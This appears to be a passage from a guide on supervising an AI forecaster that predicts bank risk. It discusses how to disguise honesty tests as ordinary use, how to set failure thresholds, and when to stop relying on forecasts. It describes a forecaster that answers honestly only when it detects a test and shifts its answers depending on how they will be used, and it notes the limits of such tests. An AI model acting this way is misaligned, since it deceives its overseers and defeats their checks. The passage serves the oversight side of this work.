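A capable forecaster may notice that a question is artificial and answer honestly only during tests. The operator can make this harder by testing the forecaster on real decisions. For example, if the supervisor has no strong preference between two ways of using a forecast, it can pick one at random, tell the forecaster which one it picked, and then use the forecast that way. The forecaster can't distinguish this test from ordinary use because the test is part of ordinary use.

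This check works only for minor decisions that the supervisor is willing to randomise. The forecaster might behave differently when a rescue is at stake, so good results on minor decisions are only weak evidence of how it behaves on major ones.

### When to stop acting on the forecasts

The operator should decide what would count as failure before it sees any results. If it runs five independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, even an honest forecaster has a 23% chance of failing at least one. So if the forecaster fails a check, the operator should repeat it with new questions. In the meantime, the supervisor should rely on its examiners for decisions it can't reverse.

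If the forecaster's answers about last month's overdue loans again change depending on what it is told they will be used for, the supervisor should stop acting on its forecasts. The supervisor can't safely correct for the change, because the forecaster might distort its next answer by a different amount or in the other direction. If banks do worse when forecasts about them are published than when the forecasts are withheld, the operator should stop publishing them, even if they are accurate and the forecaster is honest.

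A calibration gap matters most when it could change a decision. If the supervisor examines every bank with a reported risk of 25% or more, a bank reported at 23.3% instead of 28.7% won't be examined. With a threshold of 15%, the supervisor would examine the bank either way. If forecasts that nobody reads show the same gap, the cause is probably ordinary bias, and the supervisor can adjust for it. If the gap appears only in published forecasts, publishing corrected figures would change people's behavior, so the supervisor should stop relying on those forecasts and ask a question whose answer doesn't depend on how people react to the forecast.
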